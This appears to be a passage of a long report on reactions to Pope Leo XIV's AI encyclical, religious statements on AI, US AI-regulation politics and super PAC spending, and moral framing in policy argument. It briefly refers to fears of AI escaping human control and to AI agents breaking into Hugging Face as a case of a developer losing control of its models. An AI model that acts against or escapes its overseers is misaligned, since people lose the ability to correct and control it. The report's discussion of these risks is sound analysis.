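The encyclical disappointed people who worry about existential risk. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) compares it to an AI ethics paper from 2022 and criticizes Leo for never discussing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it. It also argues that retraining, one of his answers to unemployment, would be useless if AI companies automate work on the scale they hope to. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Haggstrom found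 Leo's treatment of wage labour superficial but would have forgiven it for the sake of an alliance against big technology companies. He thought Leo's silence about misaligned superintelligence was a worse flaw.

In one passage Leo accepts a premise of the extinction argument. He writes that developers have "cultivated" today's AI systems more than built them, because they create a framework in which the intelligence "grows" rather than designing every detail. A reader discussing *RTMH Pope Leo's Magnifica Humanitas on AI* recognised the metaphor from Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that nobody can be sure what goals a system has, but Leo does not draw that conclusion.

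Leo mainly fears that some people will use AI to dominate others, while safety researchers also fear what AI might do without anyone's orders. His arguments about dignity and personhood don't address that second fear, which doesn't depend on AI having an inner life. Sharing control of AI more widely, as Leo wants, would not help if nobody could control it. A perfectly obedient AI would solve the researchers' main problem but not Leo's, because whoever it obeyed could still use it to dominate others.

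Leo and many safety researchers also mean different things by slowing down. Leo defends "a slower pace in adopting AI", along with prudence and rigorous evaluation, while the researchers want companies to slow development. If schools and hospitals took longer to buy AI models but a company kept training more powerful ones at full speed, that would fit Leo's wording but wouldn't satisfy the researchers.

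Another reader in the same discussion suggested a theological reason for the omission, which is that Christians expect history to end with the return of Christ, and a machine takeover is hard to fit into that story. But the Vatican had discussed existential risk from AI only 16 months earlier, so doctrine can hardly forbid the subject. A simpler explanation is that Leo built on a tradition of social teaching about employers, workers and states, which deals at length with people who abuse power and very little with tools that act on their own. He also published seven weeks before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so he could not cite the best public example of a developer losing control of its models.

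One reader defended the omission to Transformer, saying that nobody knows whether AI progress will speed up or level off, and that warnings many people consider hyperbolic could backfire. That is a reasonable concern for a pope, whose authority depends on being taken seriously about other things.

### Other churches and other religions

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted a resolution on AI in June 2023, three years before the encyclical. Its delegates asked leaders in government, industry and the churches to develop, use and regulate the technology with great care and to put human dignity at the centre of any ethical rules. The resolution is not binding on Southern Baptist congregations, because each one governs itself.

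The convention's public policy arm had already organised a statement of principles by evangelical leaders in 2019. The leaders expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, and said they did not fear the future because nothing people create can defeat God's plan for humanity. Soares could agree with them about AI's abilities but would think their confidence dangerous. Leo puts much more emphasis than the evangelical leaders do on economic power and what governments owe the poor.

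More Protestant bodies addressed AI in 2026. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit in August, and the National Association of Evangelicals, which represents dozens of denominations, issued a policy statement in the autumn. Tim Higgins covered both briefly in a *Wall Street Journal* column that Mint republished. Walter Kim, the association's president, told Higgins that AI raised social questions but also the larger question of what it means to be human, which is also Pope Leo's starting point.

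The comment closest to the safety researchers' view came from Peter Prove, who directs international affairs at the World Council of Churches, a fellowship of mostly Protestant and Orthodox churches. Ecumenical News' *Disarmament of artificial intelligence message by Pope Leo backed by ecumenical groups* quotes him as writing that artificial general intelligence should have been developed in the equivalent of a level 4 biohazard facility, the kind of laboratory that handles Ebola. The quote comes from a post on his own LinkedIn page that also insulted the heads of the AI companies, so it is not the position of the Council's member churches.

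Jewish and Muslim leaders have mostly joined the Vatican's project. In January 2023 Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz, a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate, and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah, who leads the Abu Dhabi Peace Forum, signed the Rome Call. Leaders of several Asian religions followed at a meeting in Hiroshima in July 2024. Neither Judaism nor Islam has a pope, so a signature commits the signatory but not other believers. Signatories endorse principles such as transparency and impartiality, but this does not show whether they think AI could escape human control. Individual clergy have signed political statements that address that possibility.

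### Anthropic at the launch

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical alongside cardinals and theologians. He said that AI companies work under commercial and geopolitical pressures that sometimes conflict with doing the right thing, and he asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He described aspects of advanced AI as mysterious and unsettling. According to Transformer, he was also clearer than Leo about the need to redistribute AI's profits around the world.

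His presence helped the encyclical reach people in the industry who seldom read papal documents. It also helped Anthropic, which, as Religion News Service observes, has been trying to build a reputation as the safe and ethical company. Some commentators concluded that Anthropic had influenced the text or partnered with the Church. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026), in which a Catholic technology analyst explains the encyclical, disagrees. The analyst thinks the company probably supplied technical background, and points out that Leo criticises companies like Anthropic. The encyclical's silence about extinction is further evidence against the theory, because Anthropic talks about catastrophic risk more than most of its competitors do, and the subject would probably have come up if the company had influenced the text.

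Higgins also mentions a *New York Times* report that Anthropic lobbied the Vatican, without success, to change its view on whether AI could be conscious. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, responded that he was very uncomfortable with people ascribing religious force to AI models. If the report is right, the Vatican listened to Anthropic, whose founder it had invited, and still turned the company down. Even so, regular meetings let companies make their case to the Vatican, an opportunity that a laid-off illustrator does not have.

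### How a papal text reaches people

The Vatican cannot write safety standards or make a company disclose anything, as Australian Catholic University says. Pope Leo has to rely on others to spread his message, and the Church has schools, universities, hospitals and charities all over the world that could do it.

The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a web page from the Vatican department responsible for social questions, introduces the encyclical with Leo's appeal to all members of the Church. The department also produced a kit to help parishes and other groups study it, and the Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* directs readers to the kit in English and Spanish. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales' *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) shares the text, a video and infographics. These pages show only that the material was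 made available. Nobody appears to have counted how many parishes used the kit or how many priests preached on the subject.

The Church's experience with climate change suggests that much of what a pope says does not reach ordinary Catholics. In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, an encyclical on the environment that the press covered heavily. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC the following month, about 40 per cent of American Catholics had heard of it, and fewer than a quarter had heard about it at Mass. *U.S. Catholic bishops' silence and denialism on climate change* (Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke, 2021) examined 12,077 columns that American bishops wrote for their diocesan newspapers between 2014 and 2019. Only 93 of them, less than 1 per cent, mentioned climate change. Bishops have less reason to avoid AI, which does not yet divide their congregations so sharply, but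 they may still not repeat what a pope says about it.

Leo reached many people without the bishops. AP's *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026) reports that an Instagram account with more than three million followers shared his call to disarm AI, with a caption that included "I'm not even Catholic". Isabel Thurston, a 27-year-old comedian, told AP that he was the first world leader in her sphere to make an announcement on this scale. ChinaTalk argues that Leo interests non-Catholics because, right or wrong, he isn't trying to sell anything. These reactions show that his message reached people outside the Church, but mostly people who already agreed with him, and they do not show that he changed anyone's mind.

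Religious leaders can also go directly to people in power. In June 2025, the chairmen of several committees of the US bishops' conference wrote to Congress with ethical principles for AI policy. *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) reported on 1 September that the encyclical was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. A politician risks very little by endorsing a text, especially one that contains no bill to vote on.

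Higgins visited Joseph Hutchinson, a 74-year-old Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, who had preached about AI because his congregation of about 150 kept asking about it. He preached that "AI wants to be God" and linked it to the apocalypse in the Book of Revelation. He said that in some 50 years of preaching he had never heard as much anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy. Despite this warning, he hopes AI will cure diseases, and he agrees with President Trump that America should not slow down and let China get ahead.

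### Did believers change their minds?

Measuring Leo's effect on Catholics would require asking them the same questions about AI before and after 25 May 2026. Only the earlier survey exists. In March 2026 ACS Technologies, which sells software to churches, asked 1,500 Americans, 21 per cent of them Catholic, about AI, friendship and faith. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) reports that Catholics accepted AI as a tool for ministry but not as a substitute for human contact. A software vendor has an interest in finding that Catholics accept AI as a tool. Their rejection of it as a substitute for human contact resembles what Leo wrote two months later, so if a poll taken after the encyclical found that Catholics agreed with him, it would not show that he had persuaded them.

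Nobody seems to have published a follow-up survey, and a small one could reliably detect only a large change. The March survey included about 315 Catholics. With a second sample of the same size, a change of less than about eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. If 40 per cent of Catholics heard of the encyclical, as with *Laudato si'*, and it changed the opinion of one in ten of those, the figure for all Catholics would move by four points, which a survey of that size would probably not detect.

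Pollsters have asked more often whether people like Leo. OSV News' *Pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical* (2026) covers an Economist/YouGov poll from the week after the launch, in which his favourable ratings exceeded his unfavourable ones by 37 points, the widest margin of any public figure listed. Trump's net rating was 54 points lower. But Leo was already popular in Pew Research Center's *More than 8 in 10 U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2025), which found that 84 per cent of American Catholics viewed him favourably and 4 per cent unfavourably, although most knew little about him.

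Pope Leo XIV acquired critics as people learned more about him. In AP-NORC's *Most Catholics have a favorable opinion of Pope Leo XIV* (2025), 10 per cent of all Americans viewed him unfavourably and 46 per cent did not know enough to say. About a year later, after he had taken positions on immigration and the war in Iran, PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* put the unfavourable share at 27 per cent. The two polls offered different answer options, so the real increase may be smaller. In the later poll, 71 per cent of Catholics viewed him favourably. He may find it harder to persuade people about AI if they think he has taken the other side on immigration.

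### The precedent of *Laudato si'*

The best evidence on whether an encyclical can change opinion comes from *The Francis Effect* (Maibach, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015), which compared American opinion on global warming in spring 2015, before *Laudato si'*, with opinion that autumn. Worry had risen, and more among Catholics than in the country as a whole. Seventeen per cent of Americans and 35 per cent of Catholics said the pope's position had influenced their own views.

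Those figures probably overstate his influence. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, and Catholics may want to believe that they listen to the pope. Francis also visited the United States that September, which kept him in the news, and governments were preparing for the Paris climate conference. The larger increase among Catholics is better evidence of his influence, because the conference should have affected Catholics and others about equally.

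Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) reached a less encouraging result in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* They surveyed 2,755 Americans, about half before the encyclical and half after. Overall, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned about climate change than people who had not. Liberals who knew about it were more concerned than other liberals, but conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics' political and religious loyalties were in conflict, and those who knew about the encyclical tended to resolve the conflict by rating the pope as less credible on climate change.

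Some of the difference between the groups would have existed even if Francis had written nothing, so the encyclical may have backfired less than it appears to have. People who had heard of it probably followed the news more closely than people who had not, and Americans who follow politics closely were already more divided on climate change.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Schuldt, Pearson and colleagues (2017), in *Brief exposure to Pope Francis heightens moral beliefs about climate change*, showed some Americans a photograph of Francis before asking for their views. Those who saw it were more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was larger among Republicans than among Democrats. Conservatives may therefore respond well to a reminder of the pope and badly to news coverage that presents him as an ally of their opponents. But the experiment measured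 an immediate response, and a photograph is a much weaker stimulus than months of argument about an encyclical.

AI has been a less partisan issue for Pope Leo than climate change was for Pope Francis. By 2015, Republicans and Democrats had been fighting about climate change for two decades, so conservatives had a party position to defend. Most voters had not linked AI to either party by March 2026, so a conservative Catholic could agree with Leo that spring without disagreeing with her party. By October, Trump was calling warnings about AI a hoax, which made that harder. A conservative Catholic who trusts both men now has to decide which of them is less credible on AI. In 2015, many Catholics in a similar position decided the pope was less credible.

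## How politicians and campaign groups took up the issue

Several of President Trump's conservative allies disagree with him about AI and sound much like the left wing of the Democratic Party. Politicians in both groups had attacked large technology companies for years before they took up AI risk, and most of them describe it as another way those companies harm ordinary people.

### Left and right

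In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The tests would check whether a system could be turned into a weapon or escape human control, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for refusing at no less than $1 million a day.

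Hawley complained in a press release that the technology's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported", and promised to track dangers to national security, civil liberties and workers. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, welcomed the bill as an exciting step towards preventing catastrophic and existential risks. Both could support the same tests without agreeing on which risks worried them most.

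Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race" (NOTUS, *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*). In March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, announced a bill to stop the building and expansion of data centres until Congress regulates AI. Sanders told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he wanted to slow the technology down to give Congress time to debate the rules. Ocasio-Cortez gave more immediate reasons, including government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

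A construction ban is an imprecise way to slow AI, because companies could keep training models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, called the proposal "China First". But the bill lets Sanders appeal both to people angry about data centre construction and to people afraid that AI will cause human extinction.

The draft bill that Senator Bernie Sanders's office published also quotes the 2023 pause letter at length and cites Hinton and Bengio. Such direct evidence that a bill drew on a warning is unusual, but Sanders might have proposed the same ban if nobody had written the letter.

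The best-known critic on the right is Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who has long attacked technology billionaires on his show *War Room*. Other conservatives object on behalf of families and churches. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said the president's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it represented Big Tech. Toscano wanted Trump to listen to child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers.

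### The statement on superintelligence

Bannon also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

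Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as they had signed earlier warnings, but this time alongside people less associated with the issue. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the actor Stephen Fry also signed. The religious signatories included Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence extinction statement, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

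Members of the public could also sign the statement. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported more than 29,000 signatures in the first days, and the statement's website later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition. Signing online takes little effort, so the variety of famous signatories is better evidence of a wider coalition than the total number of signatures.

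The signatories interpreted the proposal differently. Moore thinks superintelligent machines would be dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and serves advertisements, which he said was what the companies really meant by "superintelligence". Existing chatbots can already do these things. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said experts wanted to ban superintelligence, while Russell said in the same announcement that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures.

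Signing committed people to very little, because the statement names no law, enforcer or deadline and doesn't ask anyone to stop building today's AI. A signatory could support Hawley's bill, Sanders's or neither. Most of the political figures the Institute publicised had left office. Its newsletter mentions seven former members of Congress, although at least one sitting member, Don Beyer of Virginia, also signed. The newsletter lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not the heads of those companies, who had all signed the extinction statement in 2023.

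Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought this vagueness hid a serious problem. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Ball's argument that one country's ban would not stop the others, so a real prohibition would need a global authority. Ball thought an authority strong enough to enforce the ban might be more dangerous than the technology it prohibited. He also doubted that researchers could show a system was safe if the law prevented them from building anything like it.

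Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. That is true, and a country can enforce them whatever its neighbours do. Others pointed out that governments already keep unsafe products off the market without a world authority. thezvi, who signed, added that if superintelligence is many years away, as some opponents of the statement believe, a ban would hardly affect anyone's work for now. Ball's objection is a good reason not to treat the statement as a policy, but a weaker reason not to sign it, because people often agree on a goal before they know how to reach it.

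### Campaigners and protesters

The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff, according to Hardin, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for AI regulation. Much of its money comes from a single 2021 gift of cryptocurrency, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Like other campaigners, the Institute has shifted its focus towards harms that more people recognise. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, directed state agencies to work with the Institute on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps and on training for crisis counsellors.

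The protest groups are much smaller. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, and Stop AI, in San Francisco, organise demonstrations outside AI companies' offices. Their early protests usually drew dozens of people. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a Stop AI activist, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. Such actions cost little and make good pictures, but members of Congress have little reason to fear a few dozen protesters in another state. In 2026 they began to face pressure from groups with far more money.

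### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts of money on elections but cannot give any to candidates. In 2024 Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, then a senator for Ohio. Brown lost his seat, and other politicians noticed.

AI investors copied the method in August 2025, when they launched Leading the Future. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission. It wants Congress to pass a single, light set of national rules that would override state AI laws, an approach known as preemption.

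Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to oppose it (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that promoted Hawley's bill. Public First wants stricter safeguards and opposes freezing state laws unless Congress replaces them with adequate federal ones. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit in the same network.

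Reporters often call one side "pro-AI" and the other "pro-safety", but the two sides overlap. According to an article republished by the Office of Representative Ted Lieu, both support some rules, such as protections for children online, and they differ most over the states' power to regulate.

Many of the advertisements do not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement calling Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House of Representatives, a "MAGA warrior". The closest it came to mentioning AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China". Such an advertisement can help elect a friendly congressman, but it can do little to change what voters think about AI or how much they care about it.

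### The Bores primary

The two networks spent most heavily on the Democratic primary for a safely Democratic congressional seat in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and former computer engineer. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and disclose serious incidents. He campaigned for independent testing of frontier AI and plans for a possible "kill switch".

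Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat Bores. In its first television advertisement, the group argued that his law would crush innovation and cost New York jobs. In later ones, it attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that helps the government enforce immigration law. Bores said he had quit over that work. The group spent just over $8 million against him in total.

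Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* puts spending in support of Bores at more than $19 million. Public First's Democratic arm spent over $13 million. A group funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, added $3.3 million, and another $2.5 million came from a group whose backers include AI workers and people with links to effective altruism.

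On 23 June, Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 per cent to 39. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the state's governor, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had led in prediction markets from the start.

It is unclear whether the industry's money made Bores lose. The race was close enough, at four points, for $8 million to have mattered. But his chance of winning on Kalshi, a betting market, rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. The attacks made an obscure candidate nationally known and brought in most of the $19 million. We don't know how he would have done without both the attacks and the help they attracted, and he might well have lost by more.

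The safety groups can't claim much success either. They outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, and their candidate, Bores, still lost. Polls had him nine points behind in April, and in May they had him within four points of Lasher or ahead. That could mean the groups' advertising worked or that voters were only starting to pay attention.

Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about influencing other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such spending is partly meant to warn politicians that anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input will become a target, and that Public First was signalling in turn that it would defend them. Molly White, a writer who tracks the spending, similarly said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could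 reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior congressman would have little influence over AI law, but the winning side could use its victory to influence other candidates.

The result was a mixed warning to state legislators thinking of writing AI bills. They would have seen Bores lose, but also become famous and receive more help than harm. Lasher supported a national halt to data centre construction, and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either company. Leading the Future also lost support from donors. After protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and in October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

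### Why the spending totals differ

Press reports give figures from $50 million to $185 million for AI-related money in the midterms. Most of these figures could be correct, because they cover different things.

The spending totals for the Bores race are the easiest to reconcile. Transformer's total was over $27 million, while Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found $21.3 million in federal records. The totals differ because Sledge counted only the two main networks, leaving out the $5.8 million spent by Larsen's group and the AI workers' group. Two reports after the election put Public First's share at $15 million, about $2 million more than the records Sledge used show, and neither explains the difference.

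*AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites White's tracker, which found $79 million in spending across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election. A Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, or $117 million together. White counts only spending for or against federal candidates that super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission, which leaves out, for example, the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. Public First's $63 million is its own figure and may include general advertising about AI. The highest total, $185 million, comes from *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a forum post from May that counts what companies and investors had put in, whether or not it had been spent.

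| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Sledge | The two networks, primaries only |
| $79 million | White's tracker | AI super PACs, House and Senate races |
| $117 million | NDTV Profit | The two networks, all midterm spending |
| $185 million | Forum post | Money put in by companies and investors |

In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but in June KERA News (2026) reported a little over $75 million from federal filings. The larger figure apparently included promised donations, and some donors, including Brockman, never kept their promises. The smaller figure is consistent with the just over $20 million that Stan reports the group had at the end, since $75 million less $54 million leaves $21 million.

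AI money was a modest part of election spending by any of these counts. In comparison, Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### Safe seats and a Democratic wave

According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 candidates for Congress that Leading the Future supported won (85 per cent), with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). These win rates are almost no help in judging which network was more effective.

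Leading the Future mostly supported candidates who were likely to win anyway. A network that does this can see most of its candidates win even if its money changes no votes. In a hypothetical case, if it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning without its help and 8 who each have a 40 per cent chance, it should expect about 41 of the 48 to win. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. In the closest races, most of the Republicans that either network supported lost.

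Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Carson took this as proof that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Graham might have lost by a similar margin even if data centres had not been an issue. Republicans lost nearly everywhere that year, Democrats were winning in Texas, and Graham was already in trouble when the committees stepped in during the final weeks.

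The same caution applies to the winners that campaigners for regulation often cite. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats who attacked technology companies and won, including Brown, who returned to the Senate two years after Fairshake helped to unseat him. But it was a Democratic wave, and many Democrats who never mentioned AI also won. The polls described earlier suggest that few voters chose a candidate because of AI.

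Primaries are more informative, because a national swing doesn't favour either candidate. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on them. Voters in primaries often know little about the candidates, and in safe seats the primary usually decides who wins the seat. Public First's best example is the March primary of Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman in North Carolina. It spent $1.6 million to help her, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that she was ahead by little more than 1,000 votes. With a margin that small, the money may have made the difference, but so may almost anything else that helped her.

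In California, Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC that opposes the industry, spent over $1 million against the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez, who lost to another Democrat. A fair test of whether such spending affects results would compare many targeted candidates with similar ones whose races drew no AI money, using forecasts from before the spending began. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

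Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want, either. After Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, he came out in favour of the state AI rules the group opposes. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and has said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

Leading the Future can succeed with fewer allies in Congress than Public First can. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so a few well-placed allies can be enough for a group that wants no new law, or only a weak one, while Public First needs majorities.

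### Is the concern manufactured?

Some people in the industry argue that public alarm about AI is largely a product of money. One version of this charge is that wealthy donors with unusual beliefs pay for the research, the campaigns and now the candidates. Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that Bankman-Fried had also funded before his arrest.

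Another accusation is that AI companies spread fear to get rules that suit them. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing this at the expense of start-ups. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not supported state AI laws.

The history of public opinion fits neither version well. Pew's polls showed that concern had already jumped by August 2023, two years before either super PAC network existed. Some of the donors had been active for much longer, so the dates alone do not rule out their influence. But those donors mostly paid for work on extinction and loss of control, while people in polls worry more about hacking, jobs and privacy. If rich donors had created the public's fears, those fears would presumably match the donors' own. The donors also had little to do with the residents who voted against data centres over water and electricity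 bills.

The charge against Anthropic is more plausible, because a company can believe in a rule and profit from it. According to Popular Information, the RAISE Act as the legislature passed it applied only to companies with more than $100 million in revenue. It would have covered Anthropic and spared most start-ups, so it does not fit the usual suspicion that large companies favour expensive rules that small competitors cannot afford. Anthropic could still benefit if the law forced its large rivals to do things it already does. Leading the Future's donors, who have invested heavily in AI, have at least as obvious an interest in weakening regulation.

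Money has nevertheless influenced which politicians and remedies get attention. Without $19 million in outside help, Bores would have drawn no more attention than most other state legislators. Campaigners also exaggerate their support. The Future of Life Institute's poll found that only 5 per cent of Americans favoured the current unregulated development of AI. Tegmark turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

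Public First is also less open about its donors than its cause would suggest. Public First Action does not publish its donor list, so voters who saw an advertisement for Bores could not find out who had ultimately paid for it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic gave on the condition that its money go to public education and not to elections, but a non-profit that gets $40 million for education can spend more of its other money on politics.

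## What moral language does to the policy debate

Many of the politicians and religious leaders who criticise AI companies call the companies' conduct morally wrong as well as dangerous. This moral language may affect who joins a campaign, which compromises its supporters will accept and what lawmakers think those supporters want.

### One proposal, two arguments

People can defend the same bill with or without moral framing. Suppose a bill would require developers to have their frontier AI models tested before release. One supporter might defend it as risk management, arguing that a serious accident is unlikely but would cost far more than the tests. Another might use moral framing, arguing that human dignity forbids a company to expose people to a dangerous machine for profit, so the company has a duty to show that its machine is safe.

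The risk-management argument depends on numbers. Suppose a two-month test costs $50 million and has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a $10 billion accident. The expected saving is $100 million, so the test is worth the money. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the expected saving is $10 million and the test costs more than it saves. Nobody knows the real probability, so an opponent can always propose a lower one. But people who argue this way can also bargain over details. They might exempt small models, or drop the second month if it rarely finds anything new.

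The appeal to dignity avoids the dispute over probabilities. A company can't answer it by showing that expected profits exceed expected harm, just as a factory owner can't defend locked fire exits that way. The appeal also fits more easily into a sermon or a campaign speech than a probability estimate does. But it doesn't help a lawmaker decide whether two months of testing is enough, and supporters may see a shorter test as a betrayal. It also raises objections that testing can't resolve, since a chatbot that replaces human carers in a nursing home could pass every safety test and still offend somebody who cares about dignity.

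People who hear a moral argument may not come to see the issue in moral terms. Psychologists use the term "moral conviction" for a person's belief that their attitude on a subject reflects their core sense of right and wrong. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, distinguish it from a preference, such as a taste in music, and from a convention, such as driving on the right. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how closely their feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs.

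Skitka and colleagues argue that no issue is moral by nature. Americans once saw smoking as a matter of taste, but over 50 or 60 years they came to see it in increasingly moral terms. The first American restrictions on abortion had less to do with morality than with medical licensing and doctors who wanted less competition from midwives and homeopaths. AI testing could likewise remain a technical matter or become a moral cause.

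### A wider coalition

A moral argument can win over people who would normally oppose a policy if it appeals to their values. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews about a decade of experiments on this technique, using a theory that sorts moral concerns into five kinds. American liberals put more weight than conservatives on care and fairness, and less on loyalty, authority and sanctity. Campaigners usually argue from their own values, which can leave the other side unmoved or more hostile.

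In one experiment, conservatives supported environmental laws more after reading that pollution is dirty and disgusting than after reading about the damage it does. In another, liberals supported military spending more when they read that the armed forces help to overcome inequality and discrimination. A campaigner for AI testing could similarly tell liberals that companies should not impose dangers on people who had no say, and tell conservatives that engineers should not gamble with something sacred.

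Nobody seems to have published a test of such messages about frontier AI, and the technique does not always work on other subjects. Feinberg and Willer cite several studies with inconsistent results, and they think this may be because some messages linked the policy too weakly to the value. A speaker from the other party can succeed, since conservatives preferred a Democratic presidential candidate who talked about patriotism and tradition to one who talked about social justice. But Feinberg and Willer doubt that politicians could persuade people who despise them.

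Some campaigners would refuse to use moral reframing. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals whether they would use it. Those in favour thought it would work, while those against worried about their integrity. Soares has a similar worry about warning of bioweapons when one really fears superintelligence. An atheist who calls human beings sacred to win over a church group has the same problem.

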